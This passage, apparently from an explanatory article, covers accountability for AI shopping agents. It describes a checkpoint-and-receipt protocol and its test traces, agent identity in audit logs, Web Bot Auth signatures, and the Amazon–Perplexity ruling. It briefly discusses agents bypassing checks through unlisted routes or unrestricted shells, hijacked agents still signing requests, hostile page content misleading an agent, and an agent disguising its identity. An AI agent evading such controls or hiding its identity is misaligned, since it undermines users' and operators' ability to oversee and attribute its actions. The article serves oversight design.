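The first step requires every path from a listed entry to the database to contain at least one checkpoint. One way to test this is to delete the checkpoints from the map of routes. If any path from a listed entry to the database remains, the agent can bypass the check.

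In the fourth step, the shop tests the conditions at the moment it records the order, which a check in the browser couldn't do.

The ticket is tied to one route because routes can differ in details even when the same rules apply to all of them. For example, the shop's app might add express delivery by default while its website doesn't. If the agent gets a ticket on the website and presents it through the app, the component cancels the ticket and refuses the order. The agent can then request a new ticket for the app.

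### When the confirmation never arrives

Suppose the shop accepts the order and the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the agent. An agent that treats the error page as a failed purchase will try again and buy a second kettle. The protocol avoids this by distinguishing three outcomes:

- **Commit:** every check passed and a valid receipt arrived.
- **Deny:** a check failed before the shop changed anything.
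- **Indeterminate:** the shop may have recorded the order, but no valid receipt arrived.

The lost confirmation is indeterminate, so the agent has to find out what happened before it acts again. Each ticket also carries an idempotency key, a value that lets a system recognise a repeated request:

k = H(task ID, request ID)

H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short fingerprint. When the database records the order, it marks the key as used. A second attempt at the same request has the same key, even with a new ticket for a different route, so the database refuses it. The user may still get the kettle from the first order, which the agent can look up with the key.

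This protection works only if the agent's software reuses the original request ID when it retries, because a new ID produces a different key. Zhu and Wang tell callers not to submit an equivalent new action, but the basic protocol appears to allow one while the user's permission remains valid. A limit on the number of orders, which CELLMATE can enforce, would cover this case.

### What the 3,464 traces test

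Zhu and Wang built a reference implementation with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the software, one using direct calls and the other a message queue. This gave 3,464 traces:

| Scenario | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted request | 960 | All committed |
| A request outside the permission | 960 | All denied |
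| A forbidden request through another interface | 768 | All denied |
| A ticket presented on the wrong route | 192 | Ticket cancelled, then committed with a new one |
| A change in the records before commit | 192 | All denied |
| A request from an unlisted interface | 192 | All denied |
| Reading a confidential document, then sending its contents outside | 200 | Reading allowed, sending denied |

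In separate tests of the final step, the software correctly handled 12 lost receipts. Each case had one effect and an indeterminate outcome. In another 24 tests, the software received a repeated request, which came through a different interface in half of the tests, and it never produced a second effect.

Zhu and Wang also removed parts of the protocol to find out what each contributed. A single policy shared by all the interfaces gave the right result in 1,440 of the 1,732 scenarios but missed the 292 that involved a switched route, a changed record or a forbidden combination of steps. The researchers chose the mix of scenarios, so the shares don't measure how common such cases are, but the results suggest that a good policy alone doesn't catch them.

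The perfect score shows only that the software follows its specification, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the expected results. The tests used no AI model or real application. The 12 effects cover areas such as documents, calendars and access rights, but not purchases. Even the graphical requests arrived as structured data that named the form and its fields. A system that receives click(1412, 630) would have to work out what the click means before the protocol could begin. Zhu and Wang have kept the code and traces private, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

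The guarantees cover only listed routes. In the 192 traces with an unlisted interface, the request still went to the broker, which could refuse it. A forgotten route in a real system is dangerous because requests on it may never reach the broker. Zhu and Wang say operators should restrict shell commands and scripts to a fixed set of defined operations or leave them outside the guarantees. Many desktop agents have an unrestricted shell, so a large share of their possible routes would fall outside the guarantees.

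The system in which the agent makes a change must also issue the receipts, and few shops have a reason to start issuing them. A company that runs its own accounting system is more likely to use receipts first, and could require one for every change to a supplier's bank details. The receipt would prove that the agent made the change with a valid permission, but not that the person who gave the permission understood what it allowed.

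### Which agent was it?

Most systems don't issue such receipts, so an investigator has to rely on their ordinary logs. These are of little use if an agent signs in as an employee, because both leave the same entries. On Microsoft's cloud PCs, an agent's own identity, called an Entra Agent ID, lets IT staff tell its actions from a person's in audit logs. Microsoft says Entra has a new log type for agent activity. Administrators can look up an agent's sign-ins and any operation it started or carried out in the organisation's directory.

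This helps only if the agent uses its own identity, which on Windows 365 requires the extra token mentioned earlier. Entra's logs also don't cover an outside shop's order database. If an agent buys a kettle in the user's logged-in browser, the shop receives an ordinary request with the user's session cookie, so its log will normally attribute the order to the user.

Browsers send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser, but any program can send any string. Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* that Perplexity's Comet identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

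### What a signed request proves

Web Bot Auth replaces the user-agent string with a claim that a website can check. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. An agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes that address in them. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then recognise later requests from the same source. The operator can replace its keys without losing this identity, because the website identifies the source by the web address.

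A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't establish who runs the agent. It also doesn't establish that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request, since a hijacked agent can still produce valid signatures.

At minimum, the signature covers the site's name, the operator's address and some details such as an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. Agents can also sign the page address and the type of request, but they don't have to. If they sign only the minimum, anyone who obtains the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires.

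A signature covers the body of a request only if the agent adds a fingerprint of the body and signs that too. A browser usually puts the details of an order, such as the quantity and delivery address, in the body. So a shop could hold a signature from the user's agent that would be valid whether the order was for one kettle or four. A signed fingerprint would let the shop show which order the agent sent. The user would still need the shop's receipt to show that the shop accepted it.

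Web Bot Auth doesn't identify the person behind the agent either, and a large service may sign all its customers' requests with the same key. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes such services as intermediaries that hide individual users from websites. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. If one customer's agent placed hundreds of false orders, a shop could block that customer without blocking the service's other customers.

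Web Bot Auth is in use, but it isn't yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for it in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the authentication specification was due for final review in April 2026, but the group's first version of Meunier and Major's draft didn't appear until 1 September. The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published in 2024. Rijo reports that a new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking further proposals on agent identity to the IETF.

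Companies have started signing agents' requests without waiting for the standard. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs some requests from some of its agents, but tells websites to keep relying on older checks. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents", which act for individual users and whose infrastructure or remote browser signs their requests. Signing suits an agent on a provider's servers better than one on the user's computer, where the user could copy the signing key.

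### Must an agent identify itself?

Amazon and Perplexity have gone to court over this question. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Comet browser had an agent, the Assistant, that could shop in a user's logged-in account, and Amazon alleged that it couldn't distinguish the agent's activity from a person's. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

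Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's Assistant out of Amazon users' accounts. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the Assistant as a tool. The Assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions from them, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

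According to ZwillGen, another law firm, Amazon countered that the court should attribute the Assistant's actions to Perplexity, because Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the site. The technical disagreement is similar, because someone tracing the actions would reach the user from a log of network connections but Perplexity from a log of instructions.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision, Konnath reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

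The decision doesn't give agents a general right to stay anonymous. It concerned a temporary order, not the final outcome of the lawsuit, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open how the law applies to an agent that contacts the website from its provider's servers, for example through a browser the provider hosts. They also said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service as a contract, so a shop can still try to use its terms to make agents identify themselves, even if breaking that rule isn't hacking. The decision also doesn't settle who pays if an agent orders four kettles instead of one.

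### The case against fuller records

An agent's developer might not want to identify it to Amazon, because under Amazon's terms an agent that identified itself honestly would have to stay out of the user's account and so couldn't buy the kettle there. Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to block Comet because AI agents don't look at adverts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon said that Comet posed security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Both arguments may be partly true, since a shop can have security concerns and also want customers to see its adverts.

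The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, were among those that supported Perplexity in a brief to the appeals court, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, counsel, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

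Reliable signatures would make it easier to exclude agents. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* says customers can allow, challenge, delay or block a verified agent. They could stop an agent that places false orders, or favour a partner's agent over a competitor's. The IETF WebBotAuthN Working Group's early *DRAFT Charter* warned against creating barriers to new agents or "choke points" around identity. Meunier and Major add that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender and gives a site no grounds for treating the request differently. But their draft leaves that decision to each site, and a shop that accepted only signed agents from a short list would still be following the protocol.

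*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to distinguish wanted from unwanted traffic and limit its rate without tying a request to a specific sender. This would make it harder to single out one company's agent, but it also wouldn't help a shop find out which agent had placed a disputed order. It is an individual draft from July 2026, not a working group document.

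Session recordings raise a separate privacy problem. A recording of the kettle purchase could contain the user's home address, past orders and part of a card number. On a desktop, it could also capture a private message that appears during the run. Some of this leaves the user's computer even if nobody keeps a recording. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes the Assistant sending screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers. Storing screenshots creates a collection that an attacker could steal or a court could demand, and it may include data about other people, such as the sender of that message.

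Zhu and Wang recommend keeping ticket and receipt numbers, reasons for refusals and the results of later checks, but leaving out unnecessary details of each action. With a receipt number, the user and the shop can find a disputed order in the shop's own records, so the agent's operator doesn't need to keep a copy of the address. Storing a plain hash of the address would protect it less well than keeping no copy, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

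A short log of this kind can show which agent ordered the kettle and by which route, but not why the agent chose the wrong kettle. To find out why, an investigator may need the page the agent read, including any hostile review. One compromise is to keep screenshots on the user's computer for a few weeks and let the user decide whether to share them. In a dispute, however, the shop would have to trust that the user hadn't edited them. The mediation layer could sign a fingerprint of each screenshot during the run, which would reveal later changes without giving the operator the images.
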